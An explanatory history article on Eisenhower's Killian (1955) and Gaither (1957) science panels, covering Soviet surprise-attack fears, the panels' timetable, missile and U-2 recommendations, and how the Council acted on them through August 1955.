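# Eisenhower's Outside Science Panels on the Soviet Threat: The Killian Report of 1955 and the Gaither Report of 1957

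## Why did Eisenhower ask outsiders to judge the Soviet threat?

Dwight D. Eisenhower, president of the United States from 1953 to 1961, twice asked a group from outside the government to study what Soviet nuclear weapons might do to the country and how it should respond. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the first group, the Technological Capabilities Panel, in 1954 and 1955. Most writers call it the Killian panel and call its report of 14 February 1955, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, the Killian Report. The second group, the Security Resources Panel, worked in 1957, at first under the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither. It delivered *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, known as the Gaither Report, on 7 November 1957.

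Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, and he had the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to tell him about Soviet weapons. He still turned to outsiders, partly because his own nuclear force was vulnerable on the ground. The Killian panel is known for its foresight because its members pressed for reconnaissance and ballistic missiles before most officials accepted the need. The Gaither panel is remembered for warning of a Soviet missile lead that never came.

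### Bombers on known airfields

In the mid-1950s the American threat to the Soviet Union depended on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force's long-range nuclear force. SAC's purpose was deterrence, which its commander, General Thomas Power, described in 1960 as keeping any aggressor convinced that an attack would bring "unacceptable consequences to him".

That threat holds only if enough bombers survive to carry it out. Parked bombers are thin-skinned and full of fuel, and an enemy can find their airfields on a map. Suppose one side keeps 1,000 bombers on 30 airfields, and the other sends two bombers to each airfield, each with an even chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of the two arrives is 1 − (½ × ½), or three quarters, so the attacker can expect to destroy about 750 aircraft while losing at most 60. An air battle between the two fleets would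 give nothing like that ratio, so concentrating bombers on a few airfields gives an enemy reason to strike first.

At the time, a "surprise attack" meant a strike of this kind, aimed at destroying the other side's bombers and missiles before their crews could use them. The retaliatory force is whatever the victim can still use afterwards. In the example, that is 250 bombers, which must then fly through alerted air defences. The number of aircraft a country has in peacetime is therefore a poor measure of its ability to deter an attack.

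Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, made this calculation for real bases. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared sites by their distance from targets, supplies and the points where an enemy could launch an attack, and estimated how many bombers SAC would probably lose on the ground. Overseas bases came out worst. But a RAND paper of spring 1953 had already pointed out that SAC's bases at home were vulnerable. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of its spy planes, reports that another RAND paper alarmed Trevor Gardner, a civilian Air Force official, early in 1954. It warned that a surprise attack might destroy 85 per cent of the bomber force. That figure was calculated from assumptions about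 the number and skill of Soviet bombers, and nobody had observed preparations for such an attack.

The obvious remedies were earlier warning and faster take-off. A bomber force on alert keeps some aircraft armed and crewed so they can take off within the warning time. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) contained 50 linked measures to lengthen the warning, get more aircraft off the ground and help SAC recover after a strike.

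The hydrogen bomb made all of this harder. The first American test, in November 1952, released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The range of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so such a weapon wrecks buildings and aircraft about nine times as far away, over some eighty times the area. One bomber that got through could ruin a city, or an airfield even with poor aim. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used a fusion fuel, lithium deuteride. It released perhaps a twenty-fifth of the energy of the American device, and the Soviet Union did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955. But lithium deuteride is a solid, which suited a weapon small enough for an aircraft to carry.

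After bombers, the next threat was the ballistic missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of about 5,500 nautical miles, and an intermediate-range one (IRBM) about 1,500. An ICBM can cross the Arctic in about half an hour, while a bomber needs hours. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) judged that the defences planned for SAC in the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a weapon that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might be able to build one by the end of the decade.

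Many well-informed people thought the fear of a surprise attack was exaggerated. Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 RAND essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attacks the view, which he conceded was prevalent, that two nuclear powers deter each other almost automatically. He counted Winston Churchill and Henry Kissinger among those who held it, and noted that the diplomat George Kennan had called the American concern with surprise attack obsessive. The disagreement was more about Soviet leaders than about aircraft. A table of expected losses doesn't show whether a government would stake its survival on hitting every base at once. Paul Nitze of the State Department had argued in 1950 that the Soviet government might. In a policy paper quoted by Big Think, he wrote that once the Soviet Union could cancel American superiority by surprise, it "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth".

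In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian* (1986), Killian attributed Eisenhower's concern about the Soviet threat to his military experience and to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Asked whether the Soviet hydrogen bomb had prompted the 1954 study, Killian first answered "not particularly" and then allowed that it had certainly affected Eisenhower's thinking. Killian suspected that Soviet bombers mattered more at the time.

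### What American officials could see

Nobody in the American government could say with confidence how many bombers the Soviet Union had. By 1949 the Soviet authorities had closed their borders so tightly that secret agents, travellers and wiretaps yielded very little. Current information on Soviet military sites came mainly from questioning prisoners of war whom the Soviet Union had released. In August 1953 Philip Strong, a CIA officer, told a group of Air Force advisers that the best pictures of the Soviet interior were still the ones the German air force had taken during the Second World War. Those pictures reached no farther east than the Ural Mountains, and most reached no farther than the Volga.

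American reconnaissance versions of the B-47 bomber flew through gaps in Soviet radar coverage along the northern and Pacific coasts, and one got 450 miles inland to photograph the Siberian town of Igarka. In 1950 Soviet fighters began to attack any aircraft that came near the border, and that April they shot down a US Navy patrol plane over the Baltic. Pedlow and Welzenbach also describe a British flight over the Kapustin Yar missile range in the first half of 1953, in which the aircraft barely escaped.

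The analysts relied on inference rather than hard intelligence, meaning direct evidence such as photographs. When someone saw an aircraft at an airfield or an air show, they used the supposed capacity of Soviet factories, or official Soviet statements, to estimate how many might be in service some years later. Inference could err in either direction. The first Soviet atomic bomb came in 1949, nearly three years earlier than American experts had expected. In 1953 an American military attaché spotted a new jet bomber near Moscow, which NATO named the Bison. Photographs from the May Day air show of 1954 caused great alarm because the bomber looked equal to the American B-52, which was only then entering production. Such a sighting is good evidence that a type exists, but poor evidence of how many the factories will build or whether the aircraft can reach America and return.

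Such material gave rise to claims of a bomber gap, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range bombers in the mid-1950s, and later of a missile gap, a supposed lead in ICBMs between 1957 and 1961. Neither gap existed. Killian recalled that the early reports of a large Soviet bomber fleet were "not accurate" and said that the Air Force in particular had pushed them.

The intelligence agencies set out their agreed judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, where any agency that disagreed could record its dissent. The estimates went to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum of senior officials for defence and foreign policy. The State Department's *Draft Statement of Policy Prepared by the National Security Council Planning Board* (1954), for instance, cites two estimates. Agreeing on a text could reconcile the agencies' opinions, but it added no facts. Eisenhower complained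 about the quality of the estimates soon after he took office.

### A defence the economy could bear

Uncertainty about the enemy pushes a government to spend more, and Eisenhower did not want to spend without limit. In the State Department's 1953 *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy*, the NSC listed two principal threats to American institutions: the power of the communist countries and a serious weakening of the American economy. According to the State Department's minutes for October 1953, his advisers disagreed over how to balance the two. One side in the Council held that the country must first meet its necessary security costs, whether or not the economy stayed sound, while the other considered protecting the economy as important as defence.

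NSC 162/2, the policy Eisenhower approved at the end of that month, leaned towards limiting spending. Its paragraph on the subject, in the American Social History Project's *Basic National Security Policy* (1953), treats any threat to economic stability or growth as a danger to national security in its own right. To save money on troops, the administration relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation and regarded atomic weapons as a normal part of the arsenal. In his January 1954 speech *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the goal as "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost".

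This doctrine saved money by relying on SAC's bombers for deterrence, so it could fail if an attack destroyed most of them on their runways. It also put every new spending proposal under suspicion, including those for civil defence. A fallout shelter, which protects people against radioactive dust, is fairly cheap, but a blast shelter, which must withstand the explosion itself, costs far more. Eisenhower needed advice on which dangers were real enough to justify spending, but the people who knew most about weapons usually wanted to buy more of them.

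### The services as judges of their own programmes

An aircraft proposal of 1954 illustrates the difficulty. Lockheed offered the Air Force a design called the CL-282, in effect a glider with a single jet engine, which would fly at 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters, and photograph the ground. It later became the U-2. Air Force engineers turned it down, and the letter of rejection in June gave three reasons: the plane had only one engine, it was too unusual, and the service had already committed itself to a modified version of an existing bomber, the B-57. General Curtis LeMay, then SAC's commander, walked out of a briefing on it after remarking that he had no interest in a plane without wheels or guns. (That is the recollection of one of the briefers, 34 years afterwards.)

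The engineers had reason to distrust the engine Lockheed had chosen, and the U-2 eventually flew with the one they preferred. But each office judged the plane by its own wartime work. The Air Force had earlier planned another high-flying spy plane, but a reviewing office similarly insisted that it meet combat specifications, and the armour and heavy frame this required lowered the altitude it could reach. The president needed a way to observe the Soviet Union in peacetime, and that was no combat unit's job. Gardner and other civilians in the Air Force backed the Lockheed design but could not persuade the generals.

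Rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force made matters worse. The Eisenhower Library's *Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) describes "intensive competition among the services for prestigious missile programs". As late as November 1957, Eisenhower ordered that the Pentagon's missile director have full authority so that no "inter-service block" could occur, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Describes Science Program Parley Bid* (1957).

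According to Killian, almost all of Eisenhower's science advice came through Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who did not want scientists with doubts about the nuclear programme to reach the president. Killian was not a neutral witness, since he and Strauss later took opposite sides over a nuclear test ban. The physicist Isidor Rabi had a similar complaint about Eisenhower's predecessor, Harry Truman. He says in Physics Today's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* that Truman "didn't have his scientific people to consult" when deciding to build the hydrogen bomb.

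### The committee and its panels

Eisenhower could find such people on the Science Advisory Committee, which Truman had set up in 1951 but had made little use of. It belonged to the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that planned the use of industry and manpower in a war. Its members ran universities and industrial laboratories. Lee DuBridge, the chairman in 1954, was president of the California Institute of Technology and had directed MIT's wartime radar laboratory. Rabi had become friends with Eisenhower when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. These men had done useful work for the military in wartime, and none of them had to defend the budget of a military service.

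The panel members were outside the chain of command but had some experience with the subject. MIT ran an air defence project for the Air Force. Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, who led the Killian panel's work on intelligence, had sat on an Air Force study group that in 1952 called for high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. The panel's members already had a view on that question when they joined.

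Accounts differ on who proposed the first panel. The CIA historians Pedlow and Welzenbach credit Gardner, who criticised the committee early in 1954 for neglecting the danger of surprise attack. Killian credited Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's assistant for national security. The historians' version is probably safer, because they had documents to work from, while Killian was speaking more than thirty years later and in the same interview confused the panel with a debate about shelters. Cutler may well have helped, though. On 27 March 1954 Eisenhower told the committee he was worried about the Bison bomber and asked for its advice, and on 26 July he authorised Killian to recruit a panel.

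Each panel was temporary, with one broad question to answer, and broke up after it had reported. Its members served part-time and then went back to their laboratories and companies. They held clearances for secret material, and MIT AeroAstro, the institute's aeronautics department, describes the Killian panel's access to defence plans and programmes as unrestricted. Killian's 42 scientists and engineers held 307 meetings in twenty weeks. The panel reported directly to the president in the NSC, not through the services whose work it had examined.

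Eisenhower made the major decisions himself, usually after discussion in the National Security Council, according to the State Department's official documentary edition, *Foreign Relations, 1955–1957, Volume XIX*. According to the minutes in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Killian disclaimed any "superior judgment" when his panel presented its findings, and he acknowledged the practical obstacles to some of the proposals. The Council then sent the recommendations to the departments for study, with orders to estimate what each would cost or save.

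Both panels based their warnings on a timetable that divided the coming years into periods according to the relative strength of the two sides. The Gaither panel worked under the same committee as the Killian panel, but began with a narrower question about shelters. Two weeks after it reported in 1957, and seven weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, with Killian as chairman.

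## What did the Killian panel do, and what did it conclude?

Killian was an unusual choice to lead a study of weapons, because he was neither a scientist nor an engineer. He had edited MIT's magazine and helped manage the university's war work before he became its president in 1948. The historian David Mindell, in MIT AeroAstro's *How MIT’s 10th president shaped the Cold War*, calls him "a truly gifted administrator". Killian first brought a group of leading scientists to MIT to plan the study. They divided Eisenhower's question into three parts, each with its own working group: how well the United States could strike, how well it could defend North America, and how good its intelligence was.

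The steering committee had eight members, including Killian and his deputy, James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Telephone Laboratories. The others were Lee DuBridge; Edwin Land; Leland Haworth, who ran Brookhaven National Laboratory; Marshall Holloway, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked on the first American hydrogen bomb; General James Doolittle, who had commanded the 1942 bombing raid on Tokyo; and James Phinney Baxter, a historian and college president. Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer who later helped lead the Gaither panel, was a consultant.

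From September 1954 to February 1955 the panel averaged about fifteen meetings a week and met with every major defence and intelligence organisation in the government. Land's intelligence group had five members, in keeping with his rule that any committee he joined must fit into a taxicab. He later told Killian that the group would interview the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence and "come away worried", because the officers couldn't answer their questions.

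Killian remembered easier relations with the services. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that military representatives could sit in on meetings whenever they chose, and that the military liked the report because the panel had supported things officers "had dreamed about" but hadn't been able to move ahead on. If he was right, the panel mainly reviewed existing ideas from officers, engineers and contractors and picked out those that deserved the president's attention. The Air Force already had an ICBM programme, for example, and Lockheed had already designed the U-2.

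The members learned far more from the interviews about American programmes than about Soviet ones. They mostly accepted the agencies' figures on the size of the Soviet threat. Many of the recommendations depend, in the report's words, on "the correctness of the current national intelligence estimates".

The report that Killian delivered on 14 February 1955 has 190 pages, but the recommendations take up only ten of them. According to the State Department's minutes of the March briefing, the Council divided the 12 general and 61 specific recommendations among the departments in five lettered lists. List A dealt with striking power, B with continental defence, C with intelligence and D with communications. The State Department has published extracts from the report in its *Foreign Relations* series, but censors have removed lines from some of the recommendations.

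The written report did not include two of the panel's proposals in full, because Eisenhower wanted to keep them secret. According to MIT AeroAstro, one was the U-2, which he approved while the panel was still at work. The other was a ballistic missile submarine, which would take about ten years to develop.

### A timetable in four periods

The report begins with a forecast, the "Timetable of Change in Our Military Position Relative to Russia", which divides the next ten years or so into four periods. Killian quoted parts of it to Eisenhower a few years later, as the president's science adviser, in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*. MIT AeroAstro summarises the rest. Much of the forecast concerns multimegaton weapons, hydrogen bombs that release as much energy as several million tons of TNT.

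| Period | Expected dates | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1955 | Decided lead in striking power, but very exposed to surprise attack | Weaker, but might gain a great deal by striking first |
| II | From 1956 or 1957 until some time between 1958 and 1960 | Larger lead, somewhat less exposed | Not yet an adequate force of multimegaton weapons and means of delivery |
| III | From some time between 1958 and 1960 | Shrinking lead; safety depends on warning, defence and protection of the bombers | May acquire that force, and possibly an ICBM |
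| IV | Within about ten years | Can destroy the Soviet Union but cannot avoid destruction | Can destroy the United States but cannot avoid destruction |

In Period I the United States had many more bombs and bombers than the Soviet Union, but its bombers were exposed and it had no reliable early warning. The State Department's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel* summarises the panel's judgement that this weakness might tempt the Soviet Union to try a surprise attack. For this period, the panel advised protecting SAC and improving the warning system as soon as possible.

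Period II would be the American high point. At the March briefing the panel reported that American designers were approaching the largest explosions that nuclear weapons could produce, while Soviet designers were not. Warning would also improve a little. Some officials disagreed about how to use such a lead. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, said that the panel expected the Soviet leaders to be more amenable while they knew they were weaker, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Stassen was promoting his own disarmament timetable, which may have influenced his account. Dulles did not want anyone to think that "obliteration and warfare" of the kind in the panel's timetable determined American foreign policy. Eisenhower took the panel to mean what he called negotiating from strength.

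In March, Eisenhower asked whether the United States, being so far ahead, should endorse a moratorium on tests of large weapons. Fisk advised against it. He said the country still needed tests, more to fit weapons to different military uses than to make bigger explosions.

Period III was the panel's real worry, and the two accounts of it differ. In MIT AeroAstro's summary, the American lead would be narrower by 1960 but the country would be better placed to see an attack coming. The passage that Killian quoted is much darker. It describes the deterrent effect of American power as "dangerously lessened" and the country as in danger of "surprise attack and possible defeat", perhaps as early as 1958. Killian was copying from the report, so his version is the safer guide to its wording. (The MIT article also puts Eisenhower's request for the study in 1953, a year too early.)

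In the darker version, the danger would arise if the Soviet Union acquired enough multimegaton weapons and the means to deliver them before the United States had both built an adequate warning and defence system and made its own bombers and missiles less vulnerable. American officials could only estimate when the Soviet force would be ready, but they could speed up their own preparations by spending money and effort. MIT AeroAstro's milder summary may describe what the panel expected if the United States finished that work in time.

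The panel thought that falling behind would harm the United States even without a war, by leaving it badly placed to resist Soviet diplomatic pressure or to apply its own.

In Period IV, in the report's words, "an attack by either side would result in mutual destruction". Each country could get enough large weapons through the other's defences that neither could win. Some people in the 1950s already saw this as fairly stable, and many did later. But the panel called the period "fraught with danger" and advised the government to push every promising technology to stay in Periods II and III as long as possible. That preference makes sense for a country that starts out ahead. In Period II the United States could deter an attack and would probably survive if deterrence failed, whereas in Period IV it would have only deterrence.

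### What the panel predicted

The panel made few firm predictions about the Soviet Union. It expected the Soviet force to be large enough for mutual destruction within about ten years, and it gave a range of years in which that force might become dangerous. It did not say definitely whether Soviet leaders would attack, but it said a vulnerable SAC might tempt them to.

The panel was just as cautious about missiles. In the passage Killian quoted, it wrote that if the United States got an ICBM first, it could keep an advantage for as long as the Soviet Union had none. If the Soviet Union got one first, it "might gain a comparable position of advantage". The panel did not predict in that passage which country would be first, or when. The Gaither panel was later much more specific about a Soviet lead.

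The dates in the timetable depended on intelligence estimates. In August 1955, six months after the report, Sprague told the Council that the members concerned had reconsidered Period II in light of recent intelligence and unanimously agreed that it might end nearer the end of 1958 than 1960. According to the State Department's minutes, the estimates had risen for Soviet means of delivery but not for nuclear weapons. In 1955 the means of delivery were chiefly bombers, whose future numbers still had to be inferred. The panel members thus moved an important date because of the kind of evidence they had called inadequate in their own report.

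Eisenhower told the same meeting that "in everything we have placed reliance on the Timetable", and the Council ordered a review of it.

### Missiles to add to the bombers

The panel's best-known written recommendation was that the National Security Council formally recognise the existing Air Force ICBM programme as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority", as quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation. The panel wanted the Council to rank the programme above other claims on money and engineers. Inside the Air Force the missile had to compete with bombers, and a decision by the president would settle that competition.

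The argument for giving the ICBM priority held even without a Soviet lead, because the missile would give an advantage to whichever country had it first. Starting early would mean spending money sooner than necessary if the Soviet programme proved slow, but waiting could leave the United States in the worst version of Period III if it proved fast. Someone who doubted the intelligence estimates could still accept this reasoning, though how much to spend would depend on how likely a fast programme seemed.

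The panel also recommended a 1,500-mile missile and wanted the government to consider launching it from ships as well as from land. A missile of that range is easier to build than an intercontinental one because it doesn't have to reach such a high speed. But it cannot reach the Soviet heartland from the continental United States, so it has to be launched from allied territory or a ship. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, pointed out in August that the country might not always have its overseas bases. Launching from ships would reduce its dependence on them.

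Stassen also argued that a 1,500-mile missile was worth more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, because American bases were much closer to Soviet targets than Soviet territory was to American industry. He thought it could cancel the advantage the Soviet Union would gain by building an ICBM first, so he wanted it to be a separate project and not merely a by-product of the ICBM.

Sprague told the Council that neither missile would replace the manned bomber. A missile could be used only once, carried a much smaller warhead for the nuclear material it used, and was less accurate, but it was "a nasty thing to defend against". This claim was more limited than the panel's later reputation might suggest. Its members wanted missiles urgently, but they expected the country to keep relying on aircraft and also recommended faster work on high-energy aircraft fuels.

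In 1986 Killian named a sea-launched missile as one of the panel's top priorities and said that the Navy's Polaris missile submarine programme "took off at that point". The written report left open whether to base the missile on land or on ships, probably because the more definite submarine proposal was one of two that Eisenhower kept out of it.

### Protecting SAC and using the warning

The panel made a general recommendation and specific ones about the security of SAC. DuBridge told the Council in March that SAC's bombers should eventually operate from the United States. Smith, the Navy's assistant secretary for air, asked whether this was consistent with current policy. DuBridge said that it was, and that the panel did not want to replace or abandon the foreign bases. He was looking ahead to a time when the Air Force would have better long-range bombers. The report discussed in detail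 the refuelling those bombers would need to reach their targets from the United States. RAND's analysts had come to a similar view of overseas bases by calculating losses.

The panel also recommended two simpler measures, more facilities for the bombers and better security on the ground. In his later notes to Eisenhower, Killian wrote that the Science Advisory Committee had consistently favoured hardening, meaning structures strong enough to resist a nearby explosion, since the 1955 report. In 1986 he remembered it a little differently, saying that the panel had particularly supported keeping some SAC bombers in the air all the time and that underground hangars had not appealed to the Air Force. The notes are better evidence because he wrote them only a few years after the report.

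Even a small Soviet force could wreck a fleet parked on a few bases, so much of the case for protecting the bombers in these ways would hold even if the estimate of Soviet aircraft were far off.

One of the panel's general recommendations dealt with turning early warning into action and rehearsing the response. In reply, the Council ordered a study of the technical and personal links between receiving a warning and the national response. The panel also wanted closer cooperation with Canada and studies of monitoring stations on the polar pack ice, which Soviet bombers might cross.

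The panel made 17 of its 61 specific recommendations about communications, more than about any other subject. It wanted the government to make its overseas networks more reliable and less vulnerable, and to set up an office that could quickly reroute messages between them. The agencies thought such an office impractical. Eisenhower agreed with the reasoning behind it, which was that officials would need a fast way to get a warning through if the enemy jammed American communications.

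By August the panel's members had accepted government agencies' objections to two of its proposals. One would have extended American control of coastal waters beyond the traditional three-mile limit, so that the Navy could deal with hostile ships if unusual numbers of them approached the coast. The other would have let the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missile crews fire at any plane above a certain height.

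Civil defence had a small place in the report. The Council gave the Federal Civil Defense Administration the lead on only three parts of one specific recommendation. The panel did call for studies of the radioactive hazard from a large number of nuclear explosions. In 1986 Killian said the panel "unquestionably" did not think civil defence deserved a great deal of money.

### More facts, and a test for hoaxes

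The panel wrote that the government must increase the number of "hard facts" behind its intelligence estimates. It argued that better facts would provide earlier warning, make the form of an attack less surprising and "reduce the danger of gross overestimation or gross under-estimation of the threat". To obtain them, it recommended "a vigorous program" to use the most advanced science and technology in intelligence work.

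The panel turned to science because spies were not getting through. In a passage that the State Department prints in a footnote, it called the Soviet Union's border controls, police and informers "brutally effective". It said intelligence would have to depend more and more on technology, which would assist agents.

Even so, the panel recommended "a heavy long-term investment" in training covert agents as future sources of high-level intelligence. CIA officials read this, along with the report's discussion, as advice to build networks mainly outside the communist countries. Some non-communist countries might become critically important twenty years later, and agents there could also travel legally into communist countries, which was easier than crossing the border secretly.

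The panel called for an immediate programme to put "very small artificial satellites" into orbit, arguing that intelligence uses justified it. Large reconnaissance satellites would have to wait, because engineers did not yet know how to power them or how they would gather and send back information, and the rocket to launch them would come from the ICBM programme. The eventual aim was continuous observation detailed enough to identify aeroplanes, trains and buildings on the ground.

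Another recommendation asked for policies that would allow "the full exploitation of the intelligence and other advantages" of establishing something, but censors removed its central line, and what was to be established is missing from the published text.

Collecting more information would not help if the Soviet government had planted it. In specific recommendation C-4, the panel therefore asked the intelligence agencies to get better at detecting what it called "hoaxes", either by taking a broader view of their data or by devising a new method. It wanted them to begin with a National Intelligence Estimate of how well the United States had kept its most useful intelligence methods secret.

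Suppose American analysts count Soviet bomber regiments by listening to their radio traffic. If Soviet officers don't know that anyone is listening, they have little reason to send false messages. If they do know, they can invent a regiment by giving it a radio operator, or hide a real one by keeping it silent. The analysts cannot easily tell from the messages alone whether they are being deceived, but they can estimate whether the method has leaked, for instance through a captured agent or lost equipment. The panel wrote that such an estimate would suggest "the extent to which an enemy might be manipulating the information".

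The answer would only set a limit on deception. The Soviet government might know about a source and choose not to use it for deception, and analysts would then distrust true information. A secret source can also mislead without any deception if its information is incomplete. And the method does not help analysts judge evidence that the Soviet government displays on purpose, such as the bombers at the May Day air show, where everyone knows that foreigners are watching.

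The CIA's reply of June 1955 shows that the panel had found a gap. Its officials wrote that checking whether information about the Soviet Union was true was a continuing problem, and that analysts had spent considerable time on it. Yet nobody had tried to estimate comprehensively how the Soviet Union was attempting to deceive the United States, or how this affected the National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA agreed to begin a study of how far the Soviet Union had penetrated American methods, and expected to need no extra staff or money. The panel had left the job to the intelligence agencies, so they would be judging how well they had kept their own secrets.

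## What came of the Killian panel's advice, and how accurate was its foresight?

Eisenhower approved the panel's most successful proposal, the U-2 spy plane, nearly three months before the panel reported. Most of the other recommendations went to the departments for comment and returned to the National Security Council on 4 August 1955. Some of these led to missiles and satellites by 1960, the agencies rejected others, and several that the government accepted produced no results. The panel's timetable was a forecast, so it can be judged separately, against what the Soviet Union went on to build.

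### A rejected aircraft finds a sponsor

In mid-August 1954 Edwin Land went to Washington with James Baker, a Harvard astronomer who designed aerial camera lenses, to arrange briefings for the panel's intelligence group. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach's history for the CIA (1992), Philip Strong, the CIA officer who had lamented the state of American photography a year earlier, showed Land the drawing of Lockheed's CL-282 and told him the Air Force had rejected it. Land had heard a colleague mention a Lockheed design in May but had not realised it was the same aircraft. He telephoned Baker and said, "Jim, I think I have the plane you are after."

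Baker knew what he wanted because he also chaired the Intelligence Systems Panel, an Air Force advisory group that included Land. Allen Donovan, an engineer on that panel, had already worked out why the Air Force's preferred aircraft was unsuitable. To be safe from Soviet fighters, a spy plane had to stay above 70,000 feet for its whole mission. In air that thin, a jet engine gives only about 6 per cent of its sea-level thrust, so the plane needs a long, narrow wing like a sailplane's, which produces a lot of lift for little drag. It must also be very light. Lockheed's designer, Kelly Johnson, saved weight by building the airframe to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity instead of the 5.33 that military rules required. A second engine would add weight without making the plane safer, because if either engine failed, the plane would have to descend to about 34,000 feet, where Soviet fighters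 would be sure to shoot it down.

Donovan convinced his colleagues of this in September 1954. But their group reported to the Air Force, which had turned the plane down in June and was committed to two others. Land's group, however, was part of a study for the president.

In September and October, Land's group developed the design into a complete system. Baker designed a new camera, Eastman Kodak worked on a thinner film, and the chief engineer of Pratt & Whitney came to discuss the engine. The members were confident that the aircraft could find and photograph the Bison bombers and so settle the argument over their numbers. They estimated that building the planes and putting them into operation would take 20 months and $22 million.

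Land wanted civilians to fly the plane for the CIA, unarmed and unmarked, because he thought that armed military aircraft over the Soviet Union could provoke a war. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, was reluctant. He thought that the CIA's business was agents and secret communications, and Land got the impression at one meeting that Dulles considered overflights unsporting. So early in November Land and Killian went to Eisenhower. According to Killian's memoirs, the president asked "many hard questions" and then approved the plane's development, on condition that it stay clear of the Pentagon's bureaucracy and the rivalries between the services.

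The Air Force changed its mind about the Lockheed design on 18 November, when General Donald Putt, its deputy chief of staff for development, met 15 of the panel's scientists. Major John Seaberg's office had rejected the design, and its strongest objection was the engine. Seaberg told the scientists that the original engine was inadequate but that the plane would compete with its rivals if it used Pratt & Whitney's J57.

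Eisenhower gave Dulles verbal permission on 24 November. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, holds what appears to be the memorandum Dulles brought to that meeting. It names Killian and the members of Land's group. It also cites the Doolittle Committee, a separate review of the CIA's secret operations, whose members believed that "no price would be too high" for such intelligence. General Doolittle also sat on Killian's steering committee, so the two endorsements were not fully independent.

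The CIA historians credit the decision mostly to the determination of a few scientists. That seems fair as credit for getting the plane adopted, but the idea came from others. Air Force advisers had called for such aircraft in 1952, Lockheed had the design, and Trevor Gardner and other Air Force civilians had championed it since the spring. Land's group chose among the existing ideas and had the standing to go over the heads of two reluctant agencies.

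### What the first flights showed

The U-2 flew in August 1955, the month Johnson had promised. It made its first operational flight on 20 June 1956, over Poland and East Germany. Eisenhower then authorised ten days of flights over the Soviet Union, and the U-2 made five between 4 and 10 July. The first covered the Leningrad shipyards and several large airfields. The second passed Moscow and photographed the factory at Fili that built the Bison and the airfield at Ramenskoye where crews tested it. When Dulles learned that the first two flights had covered Leningrad and Moscow, he asked Richard Bissell, who ran the project, whether that had been wise, and Bissell replied, "The first is the safest."

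The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and CIA interpreters found no Bisons at any of them. The White House therefore refused the Air Force's requests for more B-52s to "catch up".

The photographs covered only nine bases, and the absence of bombers there did not prove that the factories had stopped making them, as the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* also cautions. The photographs were strong evidence against a fleet of 100, because that many aircraft would have had to be parked somewhere, but weaker evidence against a fleet of 20. Later evidence agreed with the photographs. The Bison also fell short of its designers' aims. Its range was about 8,000 kilometres, enough for a one-way trip to much of the United States. By about 1960 the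 Soviet Union had roughly 150 long-range bombers of all modern types, while SAC had more than 1,500 B-47s and B-52s.

The new evidence was slow to change the public debate because hardly anyone could know about it. When the CIA lowered its figures in November 1956 without giving the source, some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old estimates to get more money, or that the White House had ordered the new ones to save money. Many of the CIA's own analysts were not cleared to see the pictures.

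Land's group made one prediction about the U-2 that failed. It had told Dulles that the plane had "a good chance of avoiding detection", and was so light and plainly unarmed that it would "minimize affront" if the Soviet Union did find it. CIA officials gave Eisenhower a stronger assurance, that the Soviet Union would notice nothing or, at worst, get occasional vague indications. But radar picked up the first flight. On 10 July the Soviet government protested and listed much of the route of the first two missions over its territory, and Eisenhower stopped the flights that evening. He told Dulles a week later that he had "lost enthusiasm" for them, and that if the Soviet Union did the same to the United States the American reaction "would be drastic".

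The group's other technical claim, that Soviet fighters could not reach the plane, proved correct. The film showed them below it, climbing and then falling away. Edward Purcell, a physicist in Land's group, then supervised an attempt to make the U-2 harder to detect by radar. Eisenhower later allowed more flights, though sparingly. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* puts the CIA's total at 24 missions over the Soviet Union. The last ended in May 1960, when a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot the plane down.

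### The Council's decisions of August 1955

While Lockheed was testing the aircraft, the Council took up the written recommendations. The State Department's minutes for 4 August 1955 show that the agencies accepted most of them, sometimes with qualifications. The accepted recommendations included all 17 communications proposals, the programme to apply advanced science to intelligence, the search for hoaxes and the small satellite.

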